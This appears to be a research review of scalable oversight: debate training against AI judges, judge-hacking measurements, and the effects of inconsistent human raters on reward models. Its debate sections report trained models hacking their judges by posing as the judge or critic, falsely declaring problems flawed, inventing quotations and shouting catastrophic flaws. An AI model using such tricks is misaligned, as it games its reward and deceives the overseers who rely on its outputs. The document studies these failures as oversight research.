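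One model plays both roles and learns from both. Alice and Bob can also reason before they write, and neither the judge nor the opponent sees this reasoning.

In the baseline, Bob took no part, and the judge read only Alice's solution. In a third version, a program compared Alice's answer with the known one, which gave a rough upper limit on what a judge could achieve. In the other two versions, the researchers used the known answers only for measurement. Working alone, the judge solved 66.7 percent of the problems set aside for testing. The policy started slightly below that and soon overtook it.

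### Measuring whether the judge still works

When most solutions are correct, a judge that accepts everything will usually be right. Kenton and colleagues therefore tracked the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which uses four counts: correct answers the judge accepts ($C_A$), correct answers it rejects ($C_R$), wrong answers it accepts ($W_A$), and wrong answers it rejects ($W_R$).

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{C_A W_R - C_R W_A}{\sqrt{(C_A+C_R)(W_A+W_R)(C_A+W_A)(C_R+W_R)}}$$

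An MCC of 1 means that every verdict is right, and 0 means that the verdicts carry no information about correctness.

In a hypothetical example, a judge evaluates 1,000 solutions, 700 of them correct. Early in training, it accepts 630 correct solutions and 90 wrong ones, which gives a Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) of 0.61. Later, it accepts 690 correct solutions and 270 wrong ones. The reward has risen because the judge now accepts 96 percent of solutions, up from 72 percent. Its accuracy has fallen only from 84 to 72 percent, but the MCC has fallen to 0.20 because the judge now rejects only 30 of the 300 wrong solutions. Kenton and colleagues treat a falling MCC during training as the sign of reward hacking.

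### What debate changed

Without Bob, the MCC fell steadily, and accuracy on the test problems peaked at 72.6 percent and then declined while the reward kept rising. With Bob, the MCC held up for much longer, and accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent and stayed near there. Training on the true answers reached 77.3 percent, so debate closed about 45 percent of the gap between that result and the peak without Bob.

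The two-point gain at the peak matters less than the decline that followed. The researchers could find the peak because they had the answers. On a task without known answers, a developer would see only the rising reward and probably train past the peak.

The baseline model learned crude tricks: it wrote comments posing as the judge or as Bob, declared problems flawed and used authoritative language. The impersonation appeared in about 90 percent of its solutions when training was 30 percent complete. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With Bob in the game, Alice still took shortcuts and sometimes called a problem flawed, but did not develop the same tricks.

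The comparison pools only four debate runs and three baseline runs, and there was only one run with true answers. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87 percent probability that debate had the higher peak, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

They also cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate to keep two-player training stable, and only half of each batch trained Alice's solutions. Slower learning may therefore explain part of the delay in judge hacking, but it is unlikely to explain all of it. Accuracy leveled off about 40 percent of the way through, and matches between earlier and later versions of the players suggested that both had mostly stopped improving by then.

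Two other ways of helping the judge failed. Showing it two solutions and asking for the better one led to faster hacking than the baseline. When Alice had to number her steps and keep each one short, her accuracy peaked at a lower level and then fell quickly.

### The critic can hack the judge too

The result depends on the word limits. In early experiments without them, Bob's critiques grew longer until he won on almost every problem, because the judge favored length. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report in a blog post, also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, that accuracy then collapsed. The researchers think judge hacking is probably the default outcome of debate training unless something restricts the players.

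A short limit also restricts honest criticism, since a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain. Developers knew their limits worked because they could compare Alice's answers with the true ones. For a task without known answers, they would have to choose a limit without knowing whether it suited the judge.

Even with limits, Bob behaved poorly. He sometimes found steps that Alice had skipped or failed to justify, but he also quibbled about ambiguous wording and used bold type and capital letters to insist that a solution contained a catastrophic flaw. One prompt told him to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions. He often did so early in training but rarely did later, because conceding reduced his reward.

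The reward could also override bad instructions. When the researchers told Alice to give wrong answers, at first she did, and she sometimes revealed the instruction. After training, she solved the problems normally and reached nearly the usual peak accuracy. They consider this a mild test, because a model that had learned to deceive during earlier training might be harder to change than one following a prompt.

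Brown-Cohen and Kenton are not very worried about Bob's conduct, because developers keep only Alice's first answer after training. They compare Bob to a defense attorney who argues as forcefully as possible regardless of the truth. His lies do no lasting harm if Alice still learns to write correct solutions. But they acknowledge that his tricks don't inspire confidence, and a judge distracted by them could miss the flaws that debate is supposed to expose.

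A further experiment suggests that the judge was part of the difficulty. When the researchers trained Bob on solutions from a fixed Alice, using the known answers, it learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones reasonably well. But when they rewarded Bob for convincing the judge of the true verdict, it improved only slowly. They suspect that the judge was too inconsistent to learn from, or changed its judgments too rarely.

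The judge also had to rule only on the final answer. Even if Bob showed that a step was wrong, the answer could still be right, and the judge might have to solve the problem itself to find out. This removes some of debate's theoretical advantage, which is that a judge can settle the dispute by checking a single step.

### When accuracy rises and the judge gets worse

Wells and colleagues (2026) similarly trained a proposer and a critic on mathematics, again with a weaker model as judge. Accuracy rose too, but the critic learned to attack correct solutions with harsh, spurious objections, and the judge increasingly rejected those solutions.

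Both results can be true because training depends on differences in reward. Suppose the judge at first accepts 90 percent of correct solutions and 40 percent of wrong ones. After the critic learns to bluff, the judge accepts only 20 percent of correct solutions and 5 percent of wrong ones. The judge now rejects most correct solutions, but it is still more likely to accept a correct solution than a wrong one, so training still pushes the proposer to solve the problem. If the two rates were equal, the proposer would learn nothing about correctness from the verdicts.

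Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference between the studies mainly to task difficulty. Before training, the model in Wells and colleagues' experiment could already solve most of the problems and recognize most wrong solutions. Kenton and colleagues think this led the other team to weaken the model by restricting how long it could reason. A critic that already finds most real mistakes can gain little by getting better at finding them, so falsely claiming mistakes in correct solutions may be the easiest way left to earn more reward. The problems in the DeepMind experiment were harder, and both players still had mathematics to learn.

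Word limits may be another reason, since DeepMind's critic dominated the game when there were none. The studies also used different models and training methods. To separate these explanations, someone would have to run the same experiment on easy and hard problems, with and without the limits.

Researchers disagree about whether the critic needs training. Keeping it fixed would prevent it from learning to bluff. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, approximated training by generating many solutions and choosing the ones that the judge scored highest. On ten coding problems with no critic, this selection made solutions convince the judge more often but lowered their accuracy. Adding a critic reversed the fall in accuracy. Selecting the most effective critiques as well made no clear difference.

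In DeepMind's preliminary experiments, by contrast, fixed critics did no better than no critic, and the team concluded that Bob has to learn alongside Alice. Arcadia selected from at most 20 solutions per problem, which is mild pressure compared with a long training run. Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect strong optimization to find the flaws in any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, and a fixed critic would be part of such a source. An earlier experiment, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, also found signs that training against an opponent discourages models from exploiting the judge.

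### Does a stronger judge hold out longer?

Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its written evaluation to fewer than 50 words, which made it unlikely to solve the problems itself. The baseline hacked this judge faster than the original one, and a single critique protected it less well.

When Alice could reply to Bob, the weakened judge recovered much of its lost accuracy and nearly matched what the original judge had achieved with a critique alone. The original judge had gained nothing from a reply, probably because it was already doing well. Extra turns may help most when the judge is weak, which would be consistent with the complexity argument for debate. The arguments made to the weakened judge were still bad. Bob invented quotations and falsely claimed that Alice had misread the problem, and Alice answered in capital letters with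 accusations of her own.

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, compared more judges, without debate. He trained two small models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on grade-school math problems. The judges saw the problem and the solution and answered yes or no. The results for the smaller model, on 200 problems it had not trained on, were:

| Judge (parameters) | Answers accepted, start → step 150 (%) | Answers correct, start → step 150 (%) |
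|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (7 billion) | 47 → 58 | 33 → 33 |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 60 → 88 | 33 → 30 |
| Qwen2.5 (3 billion) | 57 → 91 | 33 → 25 |
| OLMo 2 (7 billion) | 59 → 94 | 33 → 21 |
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | 60 → 91 | 33 → 11 |
| Qwen2.5 (1.5 billion) | 68 → 100 | 33 → 9 |
| OLMo 2 (1 billion) | 62 → 100 | 33 → 2 |

By the end, the weakest judge accepted nearly every answer, although only 2 percent were right. When Wang used the true answers as the reward instead, the model finished at 32 percent. The falls in the table therefore come from the judges, not from the training method.

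The errors that the judges accepted looked ordinary. In one problem, three children draw 5, 8 and 28 pictures. The 1.5-billion-parameter model worked out each number correctly but added them up to 31 instead of 41. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the most resistant of the group, accepted the answer.

Within each family of models, training fooled the larger judge less. Between families, size predicted poorly how much a judge would be fooled, as the three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters show. How well a judge could tell right from wrong answers before training was a better predictor. Wang measured this by the probability that the judge would score a random correct answer above a random wrong one. Across his 12 combinations of judge and policy, judges with a higher probability tended to be fooled less in the end (a rank correlation of −0.69, with a 95 percent interval from −0.94 to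 −0.14).

Wang planned two comparisons to test whether the pace of hacking depends on the judge's own ability or on its lead over the policy. In one, the first judge had about six times as many parameters as its policy, and the second had about five times as many. If the lead set the pace, the first judge should have lasted at least as long as the second. Instead, it went halfway from its starting error rate to accepting every wrong answer in about 26 training steps, while the second, which was the better judge despite its smaller lead, took about 90. Both comparisons suggest that the judge's own ability matters more than its lead.

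Wang cautions that 12 combinations are too few to separate the two explanations statistically. The experiment also provides little evidence about the case scalable oversight is meant for, in which the policy is more capable than the judge. Only one of his judges was smaller than its policy, and that judge solved the problems about as well as the policy did. An AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, performed all the computations and wrote the manuscript under Wang's direction, and he says he checked the results.

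### What this says about human judges

All of the judges in these training experiments were language models, and nobody appears to have published a comparable run with human judges. Carro and colleagues did use human judges, but the debating models had not been trained against those judges.

Full-scale training with human judges is unlikely because it requires a very large number of verdicts, and Brown-Cohen and Kenton point out that a single attempt at a long task can already run to millions of tokens. They expect developers to use current models as judges when training the next generation, with people writing the rules of the debate and auditing the results.

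People might resist some of the tricks that worked on the model judges. A rater who saw comments posing as the judge in nine out of ten solutions would probably notice, whereas a frozen judge has no memory of earlier solutions. But if developers train a judge model on human verdicts and then freeze it, they lose that protection until they collect new verdicts. People may also have weaknesses that model judges lack, and a long training run would push the model toward exploiting those too.

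Mathematics was also a favorable test because a wrong sum stays wrong however confidently someone defends it, which gives a critic something definite to point to. Kenton and colleagues expect judges to have more trouble telling sound arguments from persuasive ones where no such fact exists. They list tasks without automatic checks as the next step. For these, Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest using a more powerful model, kept out of training, as a substitute for the true answer. This would show whether the trained model had learned to fool the weaker judge, but it would miss errors that both judges make.

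## How inconsistent are raters, and what does that do to training?

Unlike a frozen judge model, human raters change from day to day, and they also differ from one another. Suppose some raters compare a short and a long summary of a clinical trial. Their labels could conflict in three ways:

- One rater judges the same pair twice and picks a different summary each time.
- Two raters disagree because one of them skimmed the long summary or misunderstood the trial.
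- Two raters read both summaries carefully, but one wants every side effect listed and the other wants something a patient can read in a minute.

Raters who disagree because their values differ haven't made a mistake, but developers sometimes treat them as if they had. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), when OpenAI chose raters for InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, it tended to reject candidates who agreed with its researchers less than 75 percent of the time. A rule like this screens out careful people with different values as well as careless people.

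A single round of labels often can't show whether raters disagree with each other or are each unsure. Suppose 60 percent of labels favor the short summary. This could happen because 60 percent of raters firmly prefer it and the rest firmly prefer the long one, or because every rater is torn and picks the short one 60 percent of the time. Either way, two randomly chosen raters agree 52 percent of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). The difference appears only when the same people judge the pair again. Raters with firm views repeat their choices, while torn raters do so only 52 percent of the time. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a more general result that pairwise comparisons alone cannot reveal the mix of preferences in a group of raters, and that raters would have to rank three or more answers to reveal it.

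### Three measures of agreement

Percentage agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same label. In *TaP* (2025), human raters agreed on nearly 80 percent of 300 pairs of answers. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) cites 63 percent agreement between researchers and raters on HH-RLHF, a widely used preference dataset from Anthropic.

These figures look less impressive beside the 50 percent that two people would reach by tossing coins. Cohen's kappa, a chance-corrected measure, accounts for this:

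$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. If both raters use each of the two labels half the time, 80 percent agreement gives a kappa of 0.6, and 63 percent gives 0.26.

Kappa corrects for chance agreement, which matters most when one label dominates. In one check for *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark of how assistants use remembered preferences, one rater accepted all 200 items and the other accepted 199. They agreed 99.5 percent of the time, but kappa was zero, because someone who accepted everything without reading it would agree with the second rater just as often. On another question, the raters agreed 99.25 percent of the time and kappa was 0.985, because they used both labels about equally often and chance would have produced only about 50 percent agreement.

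Test–retest agreement measures whether a rater judges the same item the same way a second time. It detects instability, but not a mistake that the rater makes every time. Someone who always picks the more fluent summary would have perfect test–retest agreement. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that the same person may be reliable on some types of prompts and unreliable on others, which a single score per rater can hide.

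### Do raters repeat their own judgments?

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small test of whether raters repeat their own judgments. Participants compared two answers to a question they had previously asked ChatGPT. Only one answer used personal information about them. Three days later, ten participants judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

| Original preference | Same answer preferred after three days | Share (%) |
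|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6 |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9 |
| Both combined | 51 of 75 | 68.0 |

If every participant had a fixed preference and recorded the wrong side 20 percent of the time, independently in each session, agreement would be 0.8² + 0.2², or 68 percent. But participants could also answer "about the same", so some of the remaining 32 percent may have become indifferent instead of switching sides.

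Strong preferences seemed more stable than slight ones, as one would expect, but the sample is too small to be sure. The 95 percent confidence intervals are roughly 41 to 75 percent for slight preferences and 60 to 84 percent for strong ones, and accounting for each person having judged several pairs would widen them. The researchers nevertheless used only the strong preferences to train and test their main model.

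Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many ratings don't reflect a genuine preference. They looked for contradictions in two existing datasets. Raters in PRISM scored model responses, and raters in PluriHarms scored how harmful a prompt was, both on scales up to 100. The researchers counted a conflict when a rater's scores for two similar prompts, or for the responses to them, differed by at least 15 points. The median PRISM rater gave conflicting scores on 56.4 percent of similar pairs, and the median PluriHarms rater on 36.7 percent.

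The researchers used a model to turn each prompt into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and compared prompts by cosine similarity, which measures how closely two lists align in direction and equals 1 when their directions match. They counted prompts as similar if they scored at least 0.9 for PRISM and 0.7 for PluriHarms.

Different scores on similar prompts are weaker evidence of inconsistency than different scores on identical items, because the difference may be justified. This is a serious problem for PRISM, where raters scored the responses but the similarity measure compared only the prompts. Of 136 conflicts in the main analysis, 135 involved identical prompts, but only 65 of those also involved identical responses. In the other 70, the rater may have thought one response was better.

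PluriHarms has a related problem, because its figure comes from seven pairs of prompts, four of which Ghafouri and colleagues themselves considered meaningfully different. In one pair, for example, one prompt asked how a school records grades and the other asked what personal details it keeps about its pupils. By the definitions in their appendix, raters scored the more harmful prompt more than 15 points higher in about 106 cases. These sensible distinctions would account for over 40 percent of the 240 conflicts.

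The overall rate of conflicts in PRISM is also uncertain. Pooling all the pairs in the main analysis gives 20 percent, far below the median rater's 56.4 percent. The two can differ because raters with many pairs count for more in a pooled rate. But a robustness check with the same threshold found conflicts in 55 percent of 43,933 pairs, and the paper doesn't clearly explain why the main analysis used only 683.

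The 44 PRISM conflicts in which the prompt, response and model were all the same are more convincing. One rater scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as the absence of any real preference, 14 as opinions formed on the spot, four as confusion or inattention, and only one as a genuine but unsettled view. They inferred these causes from the content. These cases also show that such contradictions occur, but not how common they are.

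Wu's main experiment tested whether people notice when their choice is switched. Fifty participants compared answers from HH-RLHF. On four trials each, the next page presented the answer they had rejected as their choice and asked them to explain why they had chosen it. They failed to object in 91 percent of these trials, and some praised details found only in the rejected answer. This suggests that raters don't know their own reasons well. It doesn't show that 91 percent of preference labels are unstable, because the study recorded the real choices before the switch.

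### Errors that lean one way

Two sets of ratings can contain equally many contradictions and still affect training differently. The three PluriHarms pairs that Ghafouri and colleagues considered equivalent illustrate this:

| Subject of both prompts | Mean harm score, first wording | Mean harm score, second wording | Raters whose scores differed by over 30 points (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0 |
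| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2 |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2 |

Raters contradicted themselves about equally often on the app and the reactor. For the app, the contradictions canceled out and left the average almost unchanged. For the reactor, they lowered the average by 15 points, because raters tended to see the second wording as less harmful. Averaging over more raters would remove errors that cancel out, as they did for the app, but not a consistent shift like the one for the reactor.

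Ghafouri and colleagues also found that raters whose scores varied more among prompts on the same theme rated content 13 points less harmful on average. Removing the most variable raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6 percent of prompts. But prompts on one theme can differ in severity, so a rater who carefully separates mild requests from extreme ones will also have variable scores. The researchers have not tested whether removing the most variable raters would produce a better reward model.

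The strain on raters that worries Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk could produce such a lean, because they expect strained raters to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and validation. If a fraction $f$ of labels come from strained raters, and strain raises the probability of preferring the comforting answer by $\delta$, the overall probability becomes

$$\bar{p} = p_0 + f\delta$$

where $p_0$ is the probability without strain. With $f$ = 20 percent and $\delta$ = 15 percentage points, an even split becomes 53 to 47, and the fitted reward difference goes from 0 to 0.12. This looks negligible, but at an optimization strength of $\beta = 10$, a model that used to write both answers equally often would write the comforting one 77 percent of the time.

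Shared working conditions would make bias in raters' judgments harder to measure. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and judgments within a group have a correlation of 0.1, their labels provide about as much information as those of 48 independent raters.

This algebra shows what would follow if raters had a lean, but it doesn't show that strain causes one. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose the numbers for illustration, and the evidence of strain they cite comes mainly from content moderation, not from people comparing model answers. They predict that raters will favor validating answers more as their total exposure to distressing material grows. Testing this would require rater records that companies keep private.

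### How flipped labels shrink a reward

Even purely random errors can distort the reward model. Suppose attentive raters would prefer answer A to answer B 90 percent of the time, but raters accidentally record the opposite choice on 20 percent of labels. If $p$ is the true preference and $\varepsilon$ the share of flipped labels, the observed preference is

$$p' = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p)$$

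which gives 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. Under Bradley–Terry, the fitted reward difference is $\ln\left(p'/(1-p')\right)$. It falls from 2.20 to 1.05, so the reward model treats A as less than half as far ahead of B as it should.

Collecting more labels makes it more certain that A wins, but A's share still settles at 74 percent, not 90. Averaging out random errors therefore shows which option wins a comparison, but not by how much.

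If 20 percent of labels are flipped for every pair of answers, the ranking of the answers stays the same. Each observed preference moves 40 percent of the way toward an even split, so stronger preferences remain stronger. But even if attentive raters always preferred A to B, the observed preference could not exceed 80 percent, which corresponds to a reward difference of 1.39.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) models noise differently, treating a noisier rater as someone to whom all differences in quality look smaller. If they look half as large, a 90 percent preference becomes 75 percent, close to the 74 percent above. But a 99 percent preference becomes 91 percent, compared with 79 percent under the flips. This model describes a rater who struggles with close calls, while flipping a fixed share of labels describes one who sometimes clicks the wrong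 button, however obvious the choice.

### How uneven noise reverses a ranking

Attentive raters prefer a third answer, C, to B 80 percent of the time, a reward difference of 1.39. A is therefore better than C, and attentive raters comparing the two directly would choose A about 69 percent of the time.

Suppose raters get 20 percent of the labels wrong when comparing A with B, because A is long and technical, but make no mistakes when comparing C with B, because C is short and easy to check.

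| | Clean labels | 20% flipped in both comparisons | 20% flipped only when comparing A with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted reward of A over B | 2.20 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| Fitted reward of C over B | 1.39 | 0.75 | 1.39 |
| Higher-ranked answer | A | A | C |

When the noise is uneven, the reward model ranks C above A, even though no rater is biased toward C and every error is random. The same happens at any flip rate above 12.5 percent in the comparisons of A with B.

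Training would then amplify the mistake. At $\beta = 5$, a model that used to write A and C equally often would write C 85 percent of the time, whereas with clean labels it would write A 98 percent of the time. Since raters make more mistakes on answers that are hard to check, this kind of noise would push the model toward answers that are easy to judge.

Comparing A directly with C could correct the ranking. Even if raters flipped 20 percent of those labels too, they would choose A about 62 percent of the time. But preference datasets often contain only two answers to each prompt, so the reward model has to score A and C based on what raters preferred in other comparisons.

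### What noisy labels did in experiments

Experiments with deliberately flipped labels broadly fit the calculation. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) found that reward models chose the right winner about as often as before until 30 to 40 percent of labels were flipped, though their predicted preferences moved toward 50 percent as they became less confident. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), replacing half the training labels with random ones lowered average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, from 84.3 to 75.7 percent. Accuracy on some safety comparisons held up well even under heavy noise, possibly because the better answer was clearer.

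Wu flipped labels in HH-RLHF and trained two reward models on the data, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion. Flipping 10 percent of labels lowered the smaller model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. The average reward difference between preferred and rejected answers halved when about 16 percent of labels were flipped for the smaller model and about 33 percent for the larger one. For pairs with true preferences up to 90 percent, the formula above predicts halving at 19 to 25 percent, between the two results.

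Accuracy can therefore fail to show the damage, because it measures only which answer scores higher. Wu also had each smaller reward model choose the best of up to 64 responses to a prompt. As the flip rate rose, the chosen responses improved less, as scored by a reward model trained on the original labels. At a 50 percent flip rate, the choice was no better than random, yet the noisy reward model's scores kept rising with the number of responses. No people judged the chosen responses, and the original labels already contained errors.

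Heavy noise doesn't always cause this shrinkage. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), a third of 300,000 labels differed from their noiseless versions, but reward models of different sizes followed nearly the same trend as with clean labels. The researchers generated the noise from a Bradley–Terry model, which the training formula is also based on, so the errors were concentrated on close pairs. They suggest that such noise mainly increases the number of labels needed, but real raters' errors may not follow this pattern.

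To test the effect of uneven errors, Wu reversed the labels of 30 percent of the pairs. Most of the signal survived when these were the pairs with the largest reward differences, but it almost disappeared when they were the closest pairs. Reversing the closest pairs changed the smaller reward model's rankings on 40 percent of test pairs, compared with 23 percent when the clearest pairs were reversed. Slight preferences were also less stable in the three-day retest. But the experiment probably overstates the effect of ordinary fatigue, because Wu reversed every label in the chosen group, while raters who were guessing would get about half of them right.

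In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) estimated the noise in real datasets by using software to flag suspicious labels. The rates ranged from 1.4 percent in one dataset to 47.8 percent in another. They also argue that the noise is uneven, because complex or ambiguous prompts produce more disagreement.

The software had no true labels to compare with, and its estimate that 39 percent of HH-RLHF's labels are wrong looks too high. If it were correct, even researchers who never made a mistake would agree with only 61 percent of the labels, less than the reported 63 percent. Software that looks for unusual labels may also flag a careful rater whose values differ from the majority's.

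## Do the oversight proposals correct for inconsistent raters?

Debate, task decomposition, recursive reward modeling and process supervision all change the question a rater has to answer. None is designed mainly to correct for raters who would answer that question differently a week later, but debate theory includes a way to handle this inconsistency. Inconsistency also affects each proposal differently.

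### What each proposal assumes about the rater

In the original theory of debate, the judge is a program that always gives the same verdict on the same exchange. Human judges are less dependable. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, they chose the wrong answer in 12 percent of debates and 22 percent of consultancies, sometimes because they misread the exchange or overlooked key evidence. Accuracy also varied less between judges in debate than in consultancy, possibly in part because random assignment gave some judges more dishonest consultants than others. Neither the error rates nor the variation between judges shows whether the same judge would give the same verdict twice.

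Task decomposition gives an inconsistent rater more chances to make mistakes. A rater who gets 2 percent of judgments wrong will make one mistake, on average, in a task with 50 parts. Ought's judges disagreed widely even about single steps.

In recursive reward modeling, the reward model combines many labels, which removes some random error at each level. Developers could clean the labels further by taking majority votes, but this would also hide real disagreement. If 60 percent of raters have good reasons to prefer a summary, a majority vote among three raters will favor it 65 percent of the time, and a vote among 25 will favor it 85 percent of the time. A reward model trained on those votes would overstate how widely people prefer the summary.

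In process supervision, one rater error can produce several wrong labels. Uesato and colleagues count every step after the first major mistake as incorrect. A rater who wrongly objects to 2 percent of sound steps will find a mistake in 18 percent of sound ten-step solutions, and each time will also mislabel all the steps that follow. ProcessBench reduced the risk of such errors by requiring three experts to agree, but it is a test set, much smaller than the data needed for training.

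### The rater as a source of random answers

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* models human judgment as a stochastic oracle. This is a source that answers each question yes or no at random, with a fixed probability for that question and independently each time. A post by UK AISI writes the same idea as

$$H : X \to \Delta Y$$

where $X$ is the set of questions, $Y$ the set of answers, and $\Delta Y$ the set of probability distributions over those answers. Asking a question once gives one random answer. Asking it many times reveals how likely each answer is.

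Suppose Alice is reviewing studies of whether caffeine helps students learn, and she leaves one out because its method is flawed. She can claim that 75 percent of raters would see the flaw, rather than all of them. If Bob disputes this, raters answer the question, and Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 75 percent. The debaters predict how raters would answer everything else, so raters only have to judge the disputed step.

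Sampling keeps the result from depending on which rater answered and on what day. But this theory treats the probability itself as the right answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* points out that such protocols treat human judgments as defining what is correct. If 75 percent of raters see a flaw that isn't there, Alice still has to answer 75 percent. The model also doesn't distinguish one rater who wavers from a population that is firmly divided.

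Estimating a probability precisely takes many answers. With $n$ independent answers, the typical error of the estimate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For $p$ = 75 percent, the standard error is 4.3 percentage points with 100 answers and 2.2 points with 400. Halving it always takes four times as many answers.

Even when the result is only mildly sensitive to human judgments ($K = 1$), the protocol lets Alice's figure differ from the raters' by at most about 0.17 percentage points. An ordinary poll would need about 260,000 answers for a margin of error that small. The protocol's more cautious formula gives the 20 million mentioned earlier. The number of answers grows with $K^2$, and $K$ can grow as fast as the number of steps, $T$. The protocol saves human judgments on long tasks only if $K$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt{T}$.

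A single debate also isn't enough, because the theorem guarantees the right verdict only 60 percent of the time. The judge has to repeat the debate and take the majority verdict. Reaching 95 percent would take about 65 debates, which is too many to run in practice. Holland and colleagues still use this kind of repeated, independent questioning in their 2026 theoretical analysis.

### What three votes can do

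Repetition is much cheaper when a question has a right answer and raters rarely miss it. If each rater independently has a 2 percent chance of being wrong, a majority of three is wrong with probability

$$3(0.02)^2(0.98) + (0.02)^3 \approx 0.0012$$

or about 0.12 percent. For the job with 50 parts, the chance that every part is right rises from 36 to 94 percent. If the parts are checks for flaws, and any alarm leads to rejection, the share of sound reports that raters wrongly reject falls from 64 to 6 percent.

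Three votes on every part take 150 judgments instead of 50. But the third vote affects the majority only when the first two disagree, which happens on about 4 percent of the parts. Asking a third rater only in those cases gives the same majorities with about 102 judgments.

This calculation assumes that errors are spread evenly across the parts. If raters are instead always right about 48 of the parts and can only guess at the other two, the average error rate is still 2 percent, but the chance that all 50 parts are right is 25 percent. Taking three votes on each part doesn't change that, because more votes help only on parts where raters are right more often than not.

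The votes must also be independent. A rater who remembers an earlier answer may simply repeat it, so developers would have to wait before asking again or ask someone else. But a different rater may disagree with the first, and developers may not want to treat that disagreement as an error.

### How much of a debate must the judge read?

Debate could make repetition less work by reducing the number of judgments that need repeating. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) measure a judge's work by debate query complexity, the smallest number of bits (binary digits) that a judge must read from the question and the debate to be sure of the right verdict.

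In one of their protocols, as in the simplest form of doubly-efficient debate, Alice writes out every step of a calculation and Bob names one that he disputes. If each step combines two earlier values and there are $s$ steps, the judge reads

$$\log_2 s + 3$$

bits. The logarithm is the number of bits needed to identify Bob's step. The other three are Alice's result for that step and the two values it depends on. For a million steps, this comes to about 23 bits.

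They prove that a judge can decide every problem in PSPACE by reading a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length, which is close to the minimum. If a judge reads $\ell$ bits, choosing each based on the earlier ones, the verdict can depend on at most $2^\ell$ different bits of the debate and the question. So if the correct answer depends on all $n$ bits of the question, the judge has to read at least $\log_2 n$ bits. Choosing the bits at random doesn't lower this number much.

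These figures count bits read, not human judgments, and the judge in the theorem never misreads a bit. But about 20 of the 23 bits are only used to locate the disputed step, which software could do, leaving a person one small check. If people get that check wrong 2 percent of the time, a majority of three would cut the error to 0.12 percent with at most three judgments, however long the calculation was. By comparison, decomposition needed more than 100 judgments for 50 parts.

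That comparison favors debate because it assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob always finds the wrong step, and that the disputed step has a definite answer. When the dispute is about how people would judge something, the judge needs a precise estimate of a probability, which again takes a lot of work. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list debaters with limited computing power and questions about human judgment as open problems.

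### When a rater makes a mistake during a check

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* accounts for people who carry out a check wrongly. A person questions a single model about a claim and accepts the claim only if every check passes. For example, to find out whether a schedule has any conflicts, a conference organizer lists all the requirements and picks one at random. If the requirement is that a speaker's two sessions don't overlap, the organizer compares their times with the original records.

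Let $q$ be the highest chance that a false claim passes a check carried out correctly, and $c$ the lowest chance that the person carries it out correctly. In the worst case, every bungled check passes. A false claim then passes one check with probability at most

$$1 - c(1-q)$$

Over $n$ checks, the probability of accepting a false claim is at most this number to the power $n$. If the model answers every question adequately, a true claim passes every check with probability at least $c^n$. More checks therefore catch more false claims, but they also give the person more chances to reject a true one by mistake.

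In one example, $q$ is 20 percent, while $c$ starts at 98.5 percent and falls by 0.1 percentage points with each check as the person tires. The aim is to accept no more than 10 percent of false claims and reject no more than 20 percent of true ones. Only a number of checks from 2 to 11 guarantees this.

Splitting the work can help even if it adds opportunities for mistakes. In another example, someone verifies the product of two matrices. Multiplying them again would expose any error, but the person does this correctly only 93.8 percent of the time, so they could accept a wrong product up to 6.2 percent of the time. Five quick random tests, each of which catches a wrong product at least half the time, lower that maximum to 3.3 percent. They also lower the minimum chance of accepting a correct product from 93.8 to 91.1 percent.

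The researchers assumed how demanding each check would be, and the full multiplication would also meet their targets if it were half as demanding as they assumed. Their simulations used only language models, so they don't show how reliably people perform either check.

The proofs don't require mistakes on different checks to be independent, which is an advantage over the oracle model because a tired rater may make several mistakes in a row. But the person's reliability must be at least $c$ at every check, regardless of what has happened before or what the model has written. Researchers would have to establish that figure by experiment, including with a model trying to confuse people.

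### Does a panel of raters do better?

In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet worked out how often a majority is right if its members judge independently. For an odd number of raters $N$, each right with probability $p$, the majority is right with probability

$$\sum_{k=(N+1)/2}^{N} \binom{N}{k} p^k (1-p)^{N-k}$$

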